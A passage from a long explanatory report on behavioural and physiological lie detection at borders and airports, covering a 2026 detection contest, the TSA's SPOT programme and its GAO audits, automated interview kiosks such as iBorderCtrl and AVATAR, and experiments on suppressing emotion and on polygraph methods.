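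The researchers recommend using the results to suggest follow-up questions and not as definitive conclusions.

### A contest on unfamiliar data

A competition in 2026 tested whether lie detectors still work on recordings unlike those they learned from. Zhu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *SVC 2026*, describe how the entrants trained their programs on four public collections:

- 121 clips from courtroom trials, with labels based on the verdicts
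- 325 recordings of people describing pictures truthfully or falsely
- 320 clips of people talking about someone they liked or disliked
- 1,049 statements from a game on an American talk show, in which a guest and the host try to fool each other.

The programs could use voices as well as faces. In the first stage, the organisers tested them on 382 clips from a British comedy show where contestants guess whether a story is true. The organisers don't describe the recordings used for the final results.

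Eighteen teams submitted results. The winner was right 71% of the time, and the next two were right about 57% of the time.

The runners-up did worse than an accuracy of 57% suggests. Their F1 scores, which by the organisers' definitions measured how well they detected lies, were 8% and 11%, so they caught hardly any lies. The second team's figures imply that the lies it caught made up only about 2% of all the clips. It evidently labelled almost every clip truthful, and scored 57% because a little over half of the clips were truthful.

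The winning program learned something that carried over. It converted measurements of facial muscles and apparent emotion into sentences, such as a note that a movement was "clearly active", and had a large language model analyse them for signs of mental effort, conflicting emotions and suppression. Its F1 score was 64%. Few teams took this approach, at least among the three whose methods the organisers describe, and it may improve as language models do. But 71% is the best of 18 attempts, so it slightly overstates how well the program performs, and much of the training material came from people lying for fun or because a researcher had asked them to.

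### Stillness as a sign of control

Software might also look for the effort of hiding an emotion, without identifying the emotion. Burgoon argues that liars try so hard to suppress signs of discomfort that they become unnaturally still, which she calls the rigidity effect. In early experiments, liars gestured and moved their feet less than people telling the truth. In later studies, they also blinked less.

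If Burgoon is right, a good poker face would itself be suspicious. She describes two experiments that tested the idea with CERT, the program from the pain study. The first used a Concealed Information Test, in which the examiner mixes a detail that only a guilty person would recognise with similar but irrelevant ones. When the key detail came up, signs of disgust, fear, sadness and surprise varied far less in guilty participants' faces than in innocent participants'. In the second experiment, guilty participants showed the effect in eight of the ten facial movements the researchers measured.

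An average difference between groups may be too small to classify individuals. In another Concealed Information Test, Burgoon and two colleagues tried to separate liars from truth-tellers by their facial expressions, and were right less than 56% of the time. Burgoon also helped develop the theory behind the rigidity effect and co-authored the two supporting experiments, so replications by other teams would strengthen the evidence considerably.

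Nobody has established why liars become still. Burgoon suggests that they may be freezing by reflex in response to a threat, too busy thinking, taking in the situation, or deliberately controlling themselves. All of these can happen to honest people. A traveller might freeze because an officer has raised his voice, or concentrate hard because the question is in a foreign language. In Hurley and Frank's experiment, truthful students also moved their faces less when told to control them. Most of the passengers in the driving simulator, who had nothing to hide, had neutral faces throughout the ride.

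Burgoon suggests that people will move less when they are more distressed and the stakes are higher, but more when they have had time to plan. If so, a frightened asylum seeker facing unexpected questions would look more rigid than an attacker who had rehearsed for months.

Controlling an expression may also leave traces in the brain. Zhao and colleagues recorded brain activity through 128 electrodes on their volunteers' scalps. During the funny films, expressions shorter than half a second came with more activity in areas that plan movement than longer expressions did, perhaps because the volunteers were working to cut them short. During the frightening films, the brief expressions instead came with less activity in areas that process bodily sensation. Even with equipment that no checkpoint could use, the researchers did not find the same sign of extra control when people were hiding fear.

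### Opponents who know about the software

Almost none of these people were trying to defeat a program. The job applicants heard about the research only after their interviews, and the game-show contestants were trying to fool one another. The published accuracy figures therefore come from people who had not adapted to the software, but an organised group planning an attack would probably know about it.

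Learning to evade a program would, like masking, lower its sensitivity but not its false-alarm rate, because ordinary travellers would not prepare. If a program were as accurate as the one in the pain study, and half the people it would have caught learned to evade it, its likelihood ratio would fall from 5.7 to 2.8.

A little evidence suggests that some signs persist when people try to suppress them. Burgoon mentions an experiment by Nathan Twyman and colleagues in which participants remained rigid even though the researchers had asked them to use countermeasures. She gives no figures, and asking participants to try countermeasures for an afternoon is not a demanding test.

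### Software that alters the face

In a remote interview, the person being screened may also control the video. Face-tracking software can already transfer someone's expressions to a virtual character, as in *Micro and macro facial expressions by driven animations in realistic Virtual Humans* (2024). Other programs change a face so that recognition systems can't identify the person, but the face still looks natural.

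*How Private is Private?* (Wei, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured how 12 of these privacy programs affect other information in the face. The study ran the same recognition software on original and altered recordings and scored the agreement between the results from 0 to 1. Ordinary expressions were mostly preserved, with scores above 0.7 for all but one program, but microexpressions often scored lower. One program that digitally applies make-up scored 0.87 for ordinary expressions but only 0.55 for microexpressions. It also removed most of the faint colour changes that software uses to estimate a pulse, scoring 0.15.

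An officer could therefore see a convincing face on the screen while the software behind it received badly damaged signals. The programs' developers wanted to hide identity, not emotion, so this damage was a side effect. A tool designed to hide fear might do more. Wei and colleagues worked with recorded images and clips, so their results don't show how well such programs would perform in a live conversation, or whether a screening agency could detect the alteration. An agency that screens people by video would need to know that nobody had altered the picture or the sound.

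## What happened when airports and borders screened people by behaviour?

The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) paid people to assess faces in airport queues long before software could do it, through a programme called Screening of Passengers by Observation Techniques (SPOT). The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, examined SPOT several times between 2010 and 2019, so the public record is unusually full, although the TSA kept some details secret.

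### How SPOT worked

The TSA tested screening by behaviour at several New England airports in 2003 and 2004. According to GAO's 2010 audit, the agency based it partly on the procedures of El Al, Israel's airline, and cited Paul Ekman's research on emotion to support some of the signs officers looked for. From November 2006 the TSA used dedicated behaviour detection officers, starting with 644 at 42 airports and growing to about 3,000 at 176 airports by 2012. GAO's 2013 audit put the cost at about $200 million a year by then, and about $900 million in total since 2007.

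New officers spent four days in a classroom and three days practising at an airport. They had to memorise a list of signs and the points each one carried, because they added up the points in their heads. In 2011 the list had 94 entries. The TSA did not release it, but the news site The Intercept published a leaked copy in 2015. The signs included exaggerated yawning, throat-clearing and whistling.

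Officers worked in pairs. They watched the queue, with less than 30 seconds for the average traveller, and chatted to some of the people in it. If a traveller's points passed a threshold, the officers referred that person for a pat-down, a bag search, a document check and more conversation, which took 13 minutes on average. They called the police if further signs pushed the total past a second threshold, or if they found something like a false passport. Both officers had to agree that a traveller was over the threshold, but they didn't have to have seen the same signs.

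The TSA told GAO that the points were meant to make the process more objective. It had set them by professional judgement, with advice from police and other experts, and had not tested them before deploying officers nationwide. Adding up points does little to make the process objective if officers disagree about whether a sign is present. In GAO's interviews for the 2013 audit, 21 of the 25 officers said that different officers could interpret some behaviours differently.

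After watching the programme in operation, Ekman told GAO that no credible research had established whether the signs and points would work in an airport. He also wanted to know how long an officer could watch a crowd before getting too tired to do it well. Microexpressions had no official role in the scoring, and under TSA procedures, officers trained to spot them were not to use that skill when assigning points.

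In a blog post, TSA (2010) told travellers who get "frazzled easily" that they had no reason to worry, because officers first worked out what was normal at the airport and then looked for behaviour beyond that. But because this baseline was for the airport rather than for each traveller, someone terrified of flying is well above the normal level of fear in a queue, even if she is always that afraid at airports.

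### What the referral figures mean

Accounts of SPOT often quote the 2013 audit's figures of 61,000 referrals and arrests in 0.6% of them. These figures are correct but cover only 49 of the 176 airports, from October 2010 to September 2012. GAO's 2010 audit has similar figures for an earlier and longer period.

| | All SPOT airports, May 2004 to August 2008 | 49 SPOT airports, fiscal years 2011 and 2012 |
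|---|---|---|
| Referred for extra screening | 151,943 | about 61,000 |
| Passed on to police | 14,104 (9.3% of referrals) | about 8,700 (14%) |
| Arrested | 1,083 (0.7%) | 365 (0.6%) |

The police arrested 0.6% of referred travellers. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless travellers who were referred. About 2 billion passengers, nearly all of them harmless, boarded at SPOT airports in the earlier period, and officers referred roughly one in 13,000, so SPOT's false-alarm rate was far below 99.4%.

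In the earlier period, 427 of the 1,083 arrests were of people in the country illegally, 209 were for outstanding warrants, 166 were for fraudulent documents and 125 were for suspected drugs. TSA officials did not identify a direct link to terrorism, or a threat to aviation, in any of these cases. They told GAO that they did not know whether SPOT had ever led to the arrest of a terrorist. By 2013 they reported that 50 to 60 referrals had gone to other agencies to be checked for terrorist links, but they had no documents to support the number and rarely heard the outcome.

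Referrals also depended heavily on where the officer worked. GAO compared 2,199 officers and found that they made between 0 and 26 referrals per 160 hours of observation. The average was 1.6, so in two years a typical officer spent about one working day on referrals. At least 76 officers took no part in any referral during that time. The airport explained more of the variation than the officer's experience, performance score or other characteristics. The TSA suggested that airports differ in their passengers, their airlines and how readily the police respond. This is plausible, but the TSA couldn't supply the data to check it.

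### The government's own test

Arrest figures mean little without a comparison, because officers who search and question enough travellers will always find some with drugs or false papers. The sensible test is to search and question people picked at random in the same way, and the Department of Homeland Security, the TSA's parent, paid a contractor to run one. Between December 2009 and October 2010, officers at 43 airports screened 71,589 randomly selected passengers and 23,265 whom they had picked by SPOT's rules. A passenger counted as "high-risk" if officers found false documents or a serious prohibited or illegal item, or if police arrested them.

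SPOT did between 4 and 52 times better than random selection, depending on which outcome counted. In April 2011 an official from the department told Congress that the method was nine times as likely as random selection to identify a high-risk passenger. *Behavioral Science and Security* (2011), the House Science Committee's charter for a hearing on the programme that month, noted criticism that the department had deployed SPOT before validating it. A ratio of nine would be impressive, because for a rare outcome it is nearly equal to a likelihood ratio, and the best likelihood ratio for brief facial expressions at a mock checkpoint was just under 6.

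GAO obtained the data and raised several objections. The most damaging was that the two groups started the search with different point totals. Passengers selected by SPOT already had enough points to pass the first threshold, while those selected at random usually had few or none. Officers called the police at the same total for both groups, so fidgeting during the search could get a SPOT passenger referred to the police but not a randomly selected one. Because passengers at the checkpoint could be arrested only after meeting the police, the design itself produced more arrests in the SPOT group.

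The reasons for the arrests fit this explanation. Every randomly selected passenger the police arrested had false documents or a prohibited or illegal item. Most of those arrested after a SPOT referral had neither, and were arrested for reasons such as old warrants, drunkenness or disorderly conduct. Police find warrants by running names through a database, which they seldom had reason to do for the random group.

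GAO adds that, excluding arrests, the study found SPOT only "slightly more likely" to detect false documents and prohibited items. That is hard to reconcile with a minimum ratio of four, and the public version of the audit omits the detailed results that might explain the discrepancy.

Other problems made the comparison less reliable still:

- Officers knew which passengers were random, and may have searched them less thoroughly.
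- The airports volunteered, and their managers chose when and where to collect random passengers.
- The contractor collected 61% of the random sample between July and September 2010, but only 33% of the SPOT sample, so the two groups partly reflect different seasons.
- Some officers picked "random" passengers by calling out whatever number came to mind. At several airports, local officials excluded types of passenger they thought it unreasonable to search.

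SPOT may still have done better than chance, since officers who pick out people behaving oddly probably do find more drunks and more people who are afraid of the police. But the study can't establish how much better, and GAO concluded that it did not demonstrate the programme's effectiveness.

Even by the department's own figure, officers would have missed most high-risk travellers. If these travellers were nine times as likely as the average passenger to be referred, and officers referred one passenger in 13,000, each had about one chance in 1,500 of being referred. If they were 52 times as likely, the chance was about one in 250. The chance was higher at checkpoints where officers were on duty, but the TSA did not record how much of the time they were.

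The contractor also analysed 41 behavioural signs individually, using 247,630 referral reports from 2006 to 2010, and found that 14 were associated with at least one high-risk outcome. GAO repeated the analysis on the full set of reports and found 18 such signs, but also 20 that were more common among passengers who did not have one of the outcomes. The department replied that GAO's statistical methods had introduced errors.

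GAO's finding is awkward for the TSA, but it is weaker evidence than it sounds. Everyone in the reports had already scored enough points for a referral, so a passenger who lacked one sign must have shown others. A mildly useful sign can look worse than useless in such a group, because the people without it tend to have shown stronger ones. GAO thought the database was too unreliable for this kind of analysis, partly because it had room for only eight behaviours per passenger. It repeated the contractor's work mainly to check it.

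### The department's defence

In its reply to the 2013 audit, the department rejected the recommendation to limit SPOT's funding. It argued that the research GAO relied on, in which people detect lies only slightly better than chance, mostly involved trivial lies in laboratories. The department thought a suicide bomber, who has far more at stake than a student in an experiment, would show stronger signs. It also cited supportive government studies that it had kept unpublished for security reasons.

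The argument about stakes has some merit, since intense emotions leak more than mild ones. But even the murderers in the televised pleas showed no more microexpressions than the honest relatives. On the unpublished studies, officials at the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, had already told GAO in 2010 that an agency should be cautious about basing a programme on research that no outside expert has reviewed.

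The department's other main point was that SPOT officers looked for simple emotions such as fear and stress, and sent people who showed them for a closer search. They did not try to detect lies or terrorism. The department cited a 2008 report by the National Research Council, which had found the link between behaviour and mental state strongest for simple emotions, weak for deception and non-existent for more complex states. This claim is more modest and easier to defend, but it abandons the programme's purpose. In its strategic plan, the TSA said that behaviour detection had to be "dedicated to finding individuals with the intent to do harm". In the same 2008 report, the council found no scientific consensus that any behavioural surveillance was ready for use against terrorism.

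The department had a stronger case when it complained that GAO had ignored verbal cues. GAO replied that officers talked to passengers after selecting them, so what passengers said could not explain the selection. But in describing the procedure, GAO also said that officers chatted with travellers in the queue and often decided from their answers that there was nothing to worry about.

The TSA also valued SPOT as a deterrent and as one of many layers of security, and GAO accepted that deterrence is hard to measure. But when the TSA tried to calculate whether the officers were worth their cost, it assumed losses of about $50 billion every year, the scale of the September 11 attacks. It also relied on the disputed validation study for evidence that the officers were effective.

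### Profiling

Decisions leave more room for prejudice the more they rest on an officer's impression. The TSA's rules required officers to ignore race, religion and nationality unless specific intelligence justified otherwise. Five of the 25 randomly chosen officers whom GAO interviewed, including at least one from each of the four airports it visited, said that colleagues at their airport were profiling passengers. Seven more officers contacted GAO to say the same. GAO did not verify these accounts.

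Official investigations into profiling reached different conclusions at different airports. At Newark, a TSA team found in 2010 that one manager had directed limited profiling, and the agency fired the manager. An investigation in Honolulu found no evidence of profiling. In Boston, officers complained in writing that colleagues were choosing people by ethnic or racial appearance to raise the number of police referrals. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found no sign of racial profiling to meet quotas, but did find evidence of "appearance profiling".

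Nobody could settle the question with data, because the SPOT database had no field for race. The TSA later recorded the race and national origin of about 1,200 referred passengers at 11 airports to see whether such a check was possible. According to GAO's 2019 audit, the TSA stopped in October 2017 without finishing the study or analysing the results.

The best evidence comes from a similar programme in another country. Researchers there found in 2010 that officials were more likely to refer passengers for further questioning if they had been chosen for their behaviour than if they had been chosen at random. But the two groups also looked different, and the difference in referrals disappeared when the researchers compared the chosen passengers with others who had similar physical characteristics. They concluded that the first result was "more the result of profiling" than of behaviour. The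 sample was small, but unlike the much larger American study, this one could separate the effect of behaviour from that of profiling.

### The end of SPOT, and Quiet Skies

After the 2013 audit the TSA cut SPOT's budget and shortened its list to 36 signs, including how a person swallows and how wide their eyes are open. It gave GAO 178 sources in support of the new list. In 2017 GAO reported that 137 of them were news articles, opinion pieces, presentations by police and industry groups, or screenshots of medical websites. Only three of the 178 offered valid evidence for the signs they were cited for, and 28 of the 36 signs had no valid evidence. Most of those 28 had never been properly tested, so the lack of evidence does not show that they are worthless, but by then the TSA had been using behaviour detection for over ten years. A separate GAO report found that the TSA had data on how well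 its explosives dogs and baggage screening worked, but none for behaviour detection.

In 2016 Congress told the TSA to use its behaviour detection officers for ordinary screening. The stand-alone programme ended in November 2017, and the TSA abolished the officers' job and moved them into the general screening workforce. Behaviour screening continued on a smaller scale. In January 2019, 2,541 of about 43,000 screeners were trained in the shorter list of behaviours and used it mostly alongside dog teams. An airport's security director could still order them to use it on its own.

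Quiet Skies, another TSA programme, began in 2012, when SPOT was near its largest, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Wicker Sends Letter to TSA Administrator on Quiet Skies Program*. The two programmes therefore overlapped, though Quiet Skies is sometimes taken for SPOT's successor. SPOT officers watched everyone and searched those who behaved oddly, whereas Quiet Skies first selected travellers who were not on any watchlist but seemed to present a higher risk. These travellers received extra screening at the checkpoint and, according to HSToday, air marshals observed them at airports and during flights. The House Oversight Committee (2025) describes the selection itself as based on both travel patterns and behaviour.

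The two programmes shared an idea of what a dangerous person looks like. The Points Guy, a travel website, reported that the air marshals' checklist covered staring, face-touching, trips to the toilet and a jumping Adam's apple, the last of which is close to the swallowing that SPOT officers looked for. The results were also similar. From 2015 to 2019, Quiet Skies led to only one passenger being denied travel, and the department's inspector general concluded that the TSA had not planned or managed the programme properly.

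Kristi Noem, the Secretary of Homeland Security, ended Quiet Skies in June 2025. In a statement released by Sen. Paul's office, she accused the previous administration of using the programme against political opponents. She said the TSA's other vetting would continue, according to The Hill's *Noem ending TSA Quiet Skies traveler surveillance program*. Her accusation concerns whom officials chose to watch and has no bearing on whether behaviour such as a jumping Adam's apple reveals anything about a traveller.

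### Letting a machine ask the questions

GAO was more hopeful about structured interviews and automated sensors than about officers watching a queue. Its 2013 audit cited research suggesting that unexpected questions help expose liars, and that software might combine signs from the face, voice and body that a person would miss. In a 2011 pilot called Assessor, the TSA tried interviewing every passenger at a checkpoint. Officers confused the pilot's behavioural signs with those used in SPOT, and the agency decided not to expand the pilot. An automated interviewer would at least ask everyone the same questions in the same way.

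The European Union paid for the best-known attempt, iBorderCtrl, which ran from 2016 to 2019 with a budget of about €4.5 million and pilots in Hungary, Greece and Latvia. Travellers registered at home by uploading their documents, then answered an animated border guard's questions about their identity, luggage and plans while a webcam filmed them. Software built at Manchester Metropolitan University searched the video for tiny movements of the face and head, which the project called "biomarkers of deceit", and a neural network converted these into a deception score. At the border, that score would be combined with document and identity checks to decide how closely to examine the traveller.

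There is no known biological sign of lying in the face that can be measured as blood sugar is for diabetes, although the word "biomarker" suggests one. The network had learned which combinations of facial movements distinguished some volunteers who were lying from others who were not. In the developers' main published test, about 30 people packed a suitcase, and some of them then lied about it to the animated guard. The software was right about three-quarters of the time, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 3. With so few people, its true accuracy could plausibly have been anywhere from about 60% to almost 90%.

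A journalist working with The Intercept tried the system at the Serbian-Hungarian border in 2019. She answered 16 questions honestly, and the software judged four of her answers false. One traveller's result is weak evidence, but an error rate of one in four is roughly consistent with the laboratory result. She did not learn her score at the border and had to request it afterwards under data protection law.

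Patrick Breyer, a German politician from the Pirate Party, asked the EU agency that funded the project for the project's ethical and legal assessments and its results. The agency withheld much of the material to protect the commercial interests of the companies involved, and he sued. In December 2021 the EU's General Court overturned the agency's refusal to release general discussions of law and ethics, but let it withhold details of the technology. The Court of Justice dismissed his appeal in September 2023, which left much of the evidence about the publicly funded lie detector confidential.

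AVATAR (Automated Virtual Agent for Truth Assessments in Real-time) is an older American system with a similar design, developed at the University of Arizona. A traveller stands at a kiosk and answers questions from a face on a screen. A microphone records the voice, a video camera records the face and body, and an infrared eye tracker records where the traveller looks and how wide the pupils are. The Department of Homeland Security helped to pay for it, while also funding a separate project to measure travellers' bodies from a distance.

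Aaron Elkins, one of AVATAR's developers, said in 2018 that it was usually right 60% to 75% of the time and occasionally reached 80%. Its accuracy was above 90% in one small experiment with European border guards, some of whom carried false papers. The system measured whether they looked longer at the altered details when the documents were shown on screen. This is a cleverer test than looking for fear because it depends on what a person knows, not on how they feel, but it only works if the screener already knows which detail to show.

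US officials also tested the AVATAR kiosk at a real border, in Nogales, Arizona, on people applying for a programme that speeds up crossings for low-risk travellers. A Romanian trial followed at Bucharest airport in 2013. These trials could show whether people would talk to the kiosk and whether it kept working in a busy building, but not how many liars it caught, because nobody knew independently which travellers had lied.

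### Poor substitutes for an attacker

Attackers are too rare for any of these programmes to have been tested on them, so evaluators used substitutes. The quality of the evidence depends on how closely those substitutes resemble attackers.

SPOT's stand-ins for terrorists were people whom the police arrested or who carried false documents or illegal items. Many of them would have had good reason to fear uniformed officers. Someone in the country illegally, or wanted for missing a court date, may be frightened at any checkpoint and has probably not rehearsed for it. A person who intends to die on the flight may not fear arrest in the same way. In 2008 the scientific advisers at JASON criticised such studies for treating the detection of drug smugglers or people with warrants as equivalent to the detection of terrorists. The TSA knew that the connection was unproven. Its 2012 plan for measuring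 performance listed the relationship between its high-risk outcomes and actual terrorists as an item, but the agency had collected no data on it.

The interview machines were tested on a different substitute for attackers, volunteers who were told to lie. The researchers at least knew who was lying. But the volunteers had the experimenter's permission to lie, little to lose, a few minutes to prepare and no reason to practise against the machine. An attacker might show more fear than these volunteers or, after months of preparation, less, and we can't tell which from the accuracies measured in the laboratory.

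The only evidence about the people SPOT was meant to catch comes from GAO's 2010 audit. GAO traced the travels of suspects in six terrorist plots and found that at least 16 of them had passed through SPOT airports, on at least 23 occasions. One flew from Newark to Pakistan in 2008 and received training there for an attack on the New York subway. Critics go too far when they count these journeys as 23 failures, because officers did not cover every checkpoint, and a man flying to a training camp has no bomb to hide and may be no more nervous than other passengers.

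GAO suggested studying the security video from such journeys, which might show whether terrorists have behaviour in common or behave like everyone else. TSA officials agreed that this could help, but said the agency did not own the cameras and often had no access to the recordings.

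## Are physiological signals harder to control?

SPOT's officers and the interview machines at borders relied mostly on faces, voices and movement, which travellers can partly control. A smuggler with a calm face may still have a racing heart and damp palms. In experiments, hiding an emotion on the face does not calm the body, and sometimes makes it react more. This partly supports engineers' common assumption that bodily signals are hard to fake, but people can alter these signals indirectly, and can also change the feeling itself.

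### Why sweating is harder to control than smiling

People cannot sweat on purpose the way they can smile. Sympathetic nerves activate the sweat glands and tighten the small blood vessels in the skin, responding to threat, effort and temperature without a conscious decision. When the vessels in a finger tighten, less blood pulses through it and the finger cools. A fingertip sensor can therefore detect sympathetic activity through sweat, a weaker pulse or a lower temperature.

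Heart rate and breathing are easier to influence than skin conductance or finger temperature. People can't slow their heart directly, but its rate depends partly on how much they move, which they can control. Breathing is usually automatic, but people can control it whenever they like. If signals are less reliable the more people can control them, skin conductance and finger temperature should be the most reliable of these measures and breathing the least.

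### Hiding disgust with sensors attached

In 1993 Gross and Levenson recorded the faces and bodies of 85 people as they watched a disgusting film. Some only had to watch, while the others had to behave so that "a person watching you would not know you were feeling anything".

Participants who hid their feelings showed less on their faces and moved less, but reported feeling just as much as those who didn't. Their hearts slowed, while their blood vessels and sweat glands showed signs of more sympathetic nervous activity. The heart works less when the body moves less, and they were sitting unusually still, so the slower pulse does not mean they had calmed down.

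The effort of sitting still might by itself have caused the extra sympathetic activity. Gross and Levenson's next experiment, *Hiding feelings* (1997), tested this on 180 women who watched a sad film, an amusing one and a neutral one. Half had to hide their reactions to all three. Hiding them increased sympathetic activity during the sad and amusing films but not during the neutral one. Even the neutral film gave the women something to suppress, because it made people bite their lips and yawn, according to Gross's 2002 review, *Emotion regulation*. Keeping a straight face therefore seems to increase sympathetic activity only when the person is hiding an emotion. A skin sensor shouldn't flag a calm traveller who looks blank out of politeness, but it might flag a nervous flyer who is hiding her fear.

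Gross (1998), in *Antecedent- and Response-Focused Emotion Regulation*, compared hiding an emotion with trying not to have it. He showed 120 students a one-minute close-up of an arm being amputated. A third just watched, a third hid their feelings, and a third tried reappraisal, which means thinking about a situation in a way that changes its emotional effect. The reappraisal group had to take a detached view and concentrate on the technical side of the surgery.

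Coders who did not know the instructions rated how much disgust each face showed. The average rating rose by 2.3 points among the students who just watched, 0.8 among those who reappraised and 0.35 among those who hid their feelings. Only reappraisal reduced the disgust students reported.

The fingers of the students who hid their feelings cooled by about 1.1°F, compared with 0.2°F for those who just watched. Their skin conductance rose more than twice as much, but this difference was only just statistically significant, and only on a more lenient test, which Gross used because he had predicted the direction. The students who reappraised had about the same physical reactions as those who just watched, so reappraisal avoided the extra sympathetic activity but did not calm the body.

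This time heart rate did not fall in the students who hid their feelings. Gross suggests this was because the students who just watched also sat very still, so there was little movement for suppression to reduce. If he is right, how hiding an emotion affects a person's heart rate depends on how much they would otherwise have fidgeted.

Both groups of students who had to manage their emotions also showed more sympathetic nervous system activity before the film began, as they heard their instructions. Gross thought they were bracing themselves. Travellers may do the same when they see a checkpoint ahead, whether or not they are carrying anything prohibited.

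### What happened when more laboratories tried it

*Psychophysiological Effects of Downregulating Negative Emotions* (Zaehringer, Jennen-Steinmetz and colleagues, 2020) pooled 68 studies with 4,474 participants. Each result is an effect size, the difference between two conditions in standard deviations, where 0.2 is conventionally small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The table shows how hiding or suppressing an emotion changed each measure. More sympathetic nervous system activity raises skin conductance and lowers finger temperature and finger pulse strength.

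| Measure | 43 men, 1993 | 42 women, 1993 | 80 students, 1998 | Pooled average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin conductance | +0.24 | +0.46 | +0.41 | +0.11 |
| Finger temperature | −0.30 | −0.96 | −1.04 | −0.33 |
| Finger pulse strength | −0.38 | −0.81 | −0.60 | −0.11 |
| Heart rate | −0.53 | −0.21 | +0.02 | −0.09 |

The early experiments found much larger effects than the average. Only one of the four pooled figures, for finger temperature, is statistically distinguishable from zero. Suppression also lowered average blood pressure and made breathing shallower, which Zaehringer and colleagues interpret as signs of less sympathetic activity. Individual results for heart rate ranged from a rise of 0.73 to a fall of 0.71.

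Some of this disagreement comes from differences in the comparison groups. When the comparison group had no instructions about their emotions, suppression raised skin conductance by 0.19 and lowered finger temperature by 0.62. The increase in sympathetic activity was weaker or absent when researchers had told the comparison group to respond naturally. Zaehringer and colleagues suggest that this instruction makes people pay more attention to their feelings, which may change how their bodies react.

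Watching a film is also very different from answering an officer's questions. Another meta-analysis covered 12 experiments in which people hid their emotions during an active, stressful task. Suppression increased their overall physiological reaction (effect size 0.20, 95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.33), and chance is an unlikely explanation. Peters and co-authors (2014) also found more sympathetic arousal and tighter blood vessels in people who hid their emotions during a face-to-face conversation. Hiding emotions under pressure therefore seems to cause a real but small extra reaction.

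A rise of 0.11 standard deviations in skin conductance is too small to be much use to a screener. It is about as informative as the typical behavioural cue to lying, which barely separates liars from honest people.

But the body could give people away even without this extra reaction. Both groups in these experiments saw the same unpleasant material, so if their bodies reacted equally, hiding the emotion did nothing to reduce the reaction. *The consequences of effortful emotion regulation when processing distressing material*, a 2009 experiment with 29 people in each group, found no reliable difference in skin conductance between those who suppressed their emotions and those who didn't.

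One exception is a 1981 experiment, described in Gross's 2002 review, in which people who kept a neutral face during pleasant and unpleasant films had smaller increases in arousal than people who reacted naturally. But most later evidence suggests that keeping a blank face leaves the sweat glands and blood vessels about as active as before, or slightly more so.

### Trying to control the body directly

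Most of these volunteers were trying to control only what others could see. Dan-Glauser and Gross (2011) also asked people to suppress their bodily reactions. Thirty-seven women looked at emotional pictures for eight seconds each. On different trials, they hid their expressions, tried to keep their bodies from reacting, or responded naturally.

Zaehringer and colleagues report that during suppression in this experiment, the women's heart rate was 0.57 standard deviations lower than when they reacted naturally, and their breathing was 0.82 standard deviations shallower. Finger temperature and blood pressure barely changed (0.16 and 0.07 lower). So the women had some success in controlling their heart rate and breathing, which people can influence through voluntary muscles, but very little in controlling their blood vessels. Eight seconds is a short time for a finger to cool or warm up, though,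 so the experiment could easily have missed a slower effect.

It is hard to say how much of this came from deliberately calming the body, because the women's faces were equally still whether they were trying to control their expressions or their bodies. Lemaire, El-Hage and Frangou (2014), in *Reappraising suppression*, therefore question whether the women experienced these as two different tasks.

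Skin conductance seems harder to suppress than facial expression. In *Which emotion regulation strategy is efficient for whom?*, a 2024 study, researchers showed 102 students emotional pictures and told them not to let the emotion affect their faces or their physiological reactions. Their facial muscle activity fell considerably, but their skin conductance stayed essentially the same. *The simultaneous use of Emotional suppression and Situation selection to regulate emotions*, a 2020 experiment, found that suppression reduced facial expression and heart rate but had no detectable effect on skin conductance.

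Trentini and Dan-Glauser (2025), in *Maladaptive personality and the efficiency of response-focused emotion regulation strategies*, tested another 103 students. Suppression reduced activity in the muscle that makes people frown, but the researchers judged that it did not regulate emotion effectively overall. The students in these experiments had no training or feedback on their bodily signals, so the results show what people can do at the first attempt.

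Some people have little physiological response to suppress. The researchers in the 2024 experiment excluded 19 participants from the skin conductance analysis because their skin showed no measurable responses to the pictures. A screener relying on skin conductance would miss people like them even if they weren't trying to hide anything.

### Changing the feeling

A person who uses reappraisal may stop feeling afraid, and so have no fear to hide. The 1998 experiment suggests that reappraisal can reduce the feeling even when its cause is extreme. Seven students in the other two groups asked the researchers to stop the amputation film, but none in the reappraisal group did.

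Zaehringer and colleagues found that reappraisal lowered heart rate by only 0.09 standard deviations on average and did not reliably change skin conductance. Gross suggests that the amputation film may have been too powerful for reappraisal to calm the body, and that it might do so with a milder film or more time. A smuggler has more than a minute to persuade himself that the checkpoint is routine, but these experiments do not show whether that would help.

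One involuntary reaction did change clearly. People blink hard at a sudden loud noise, and harder still when they are already looking at something unpleasant. In five samples where people could choose their own way to reduce an emotion, the blink weakened by 0.62 standard deviations. The set of studies is small, but it shows that people can alter an automatic response by reducing the emotion behind it.

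Hiding an emotion may also weaken it, though earlier research mostly found otherwise. *Psychological Resilience*, a review, reports that hiding emotions had a large effect on expression but no consistent effect on negative feelings. *Conceal and Don't Feel as Much?*, by Jessica Jones and colleagues (2024), reports two experiments in which the same people tried different approaches. In one experiment, hiding an expression reduced negative emotion more than general attempts to feel less of it. In the other, it did so more than responding naturally. However, in the 2020 experiment on suppression, negative feelings grew stronger when people hid them, so the question is still open.

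Practice has a clearer effect on the body. *The impact of experimentally instructed suppression on cardiovascular habituation during repeated stress* (Tyra, Young and Ginty) describes an experiment in which 244 people prepared and gave a speech, rested for ten minutes and then did it again. Before the second round, some were told to suppress their emotions. Heart and blood pressure reactions were weaker the second time in both groups. The group told to suppress their emotions also reported a larger drop in negative feelings than the other group.

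If one repetition makes a speech less stressful, rehearsal may also make a border interview less stressful. An attacker who has passed through the same airport several times might react less than an innocent person flying for the first time. A student speech has much lower stakes than an attack, so the size of the effect at a real checkpoint is unknown.

### How the polygraph works

For about a century, police and security agencies have used physiological signals to look for lies. A polygraph records breathing, skin conductance and activity of the heart and blood vessels while an examiner asks questions. None of these measures is specific to lying, so the result depends on comparing a person's reactions to different questions.

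The most common polygraph method in the United States is the comparison question test. Suppose money has disappeared from an office. The examiner asks a relevant question, such as "Did you take the money?", and a comparison question about past behaviour, such as "Have you ever taken something that didn't belong to you?" Most people have, but the examiner steers them towards denying it. In theory, the thief reacts more strongly to the question about the money, while an innocent person worries more about the comparison question.

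An innocent person under suspicion knows which question puts their job at risk, and may react to it strongly while answering truthfully. The comparison with other questions is meant to allow for general nervousness, but it can't account for fear of one particular question.

The Concealed Information Test, which Burgoon and colleagues also tried with facial expressions, relies on recognition rather than fear of being caught. If a thief took money from a blue envelope, the examiner might ask whether the envelope was blue, white, brown, green or yellow. The thief should react most strongly to blue. An innocent person has about a one-in-five chance of doing the same, and a one-in-15,625 chance of reacting most strongly to the right answer on six such questions in a row.

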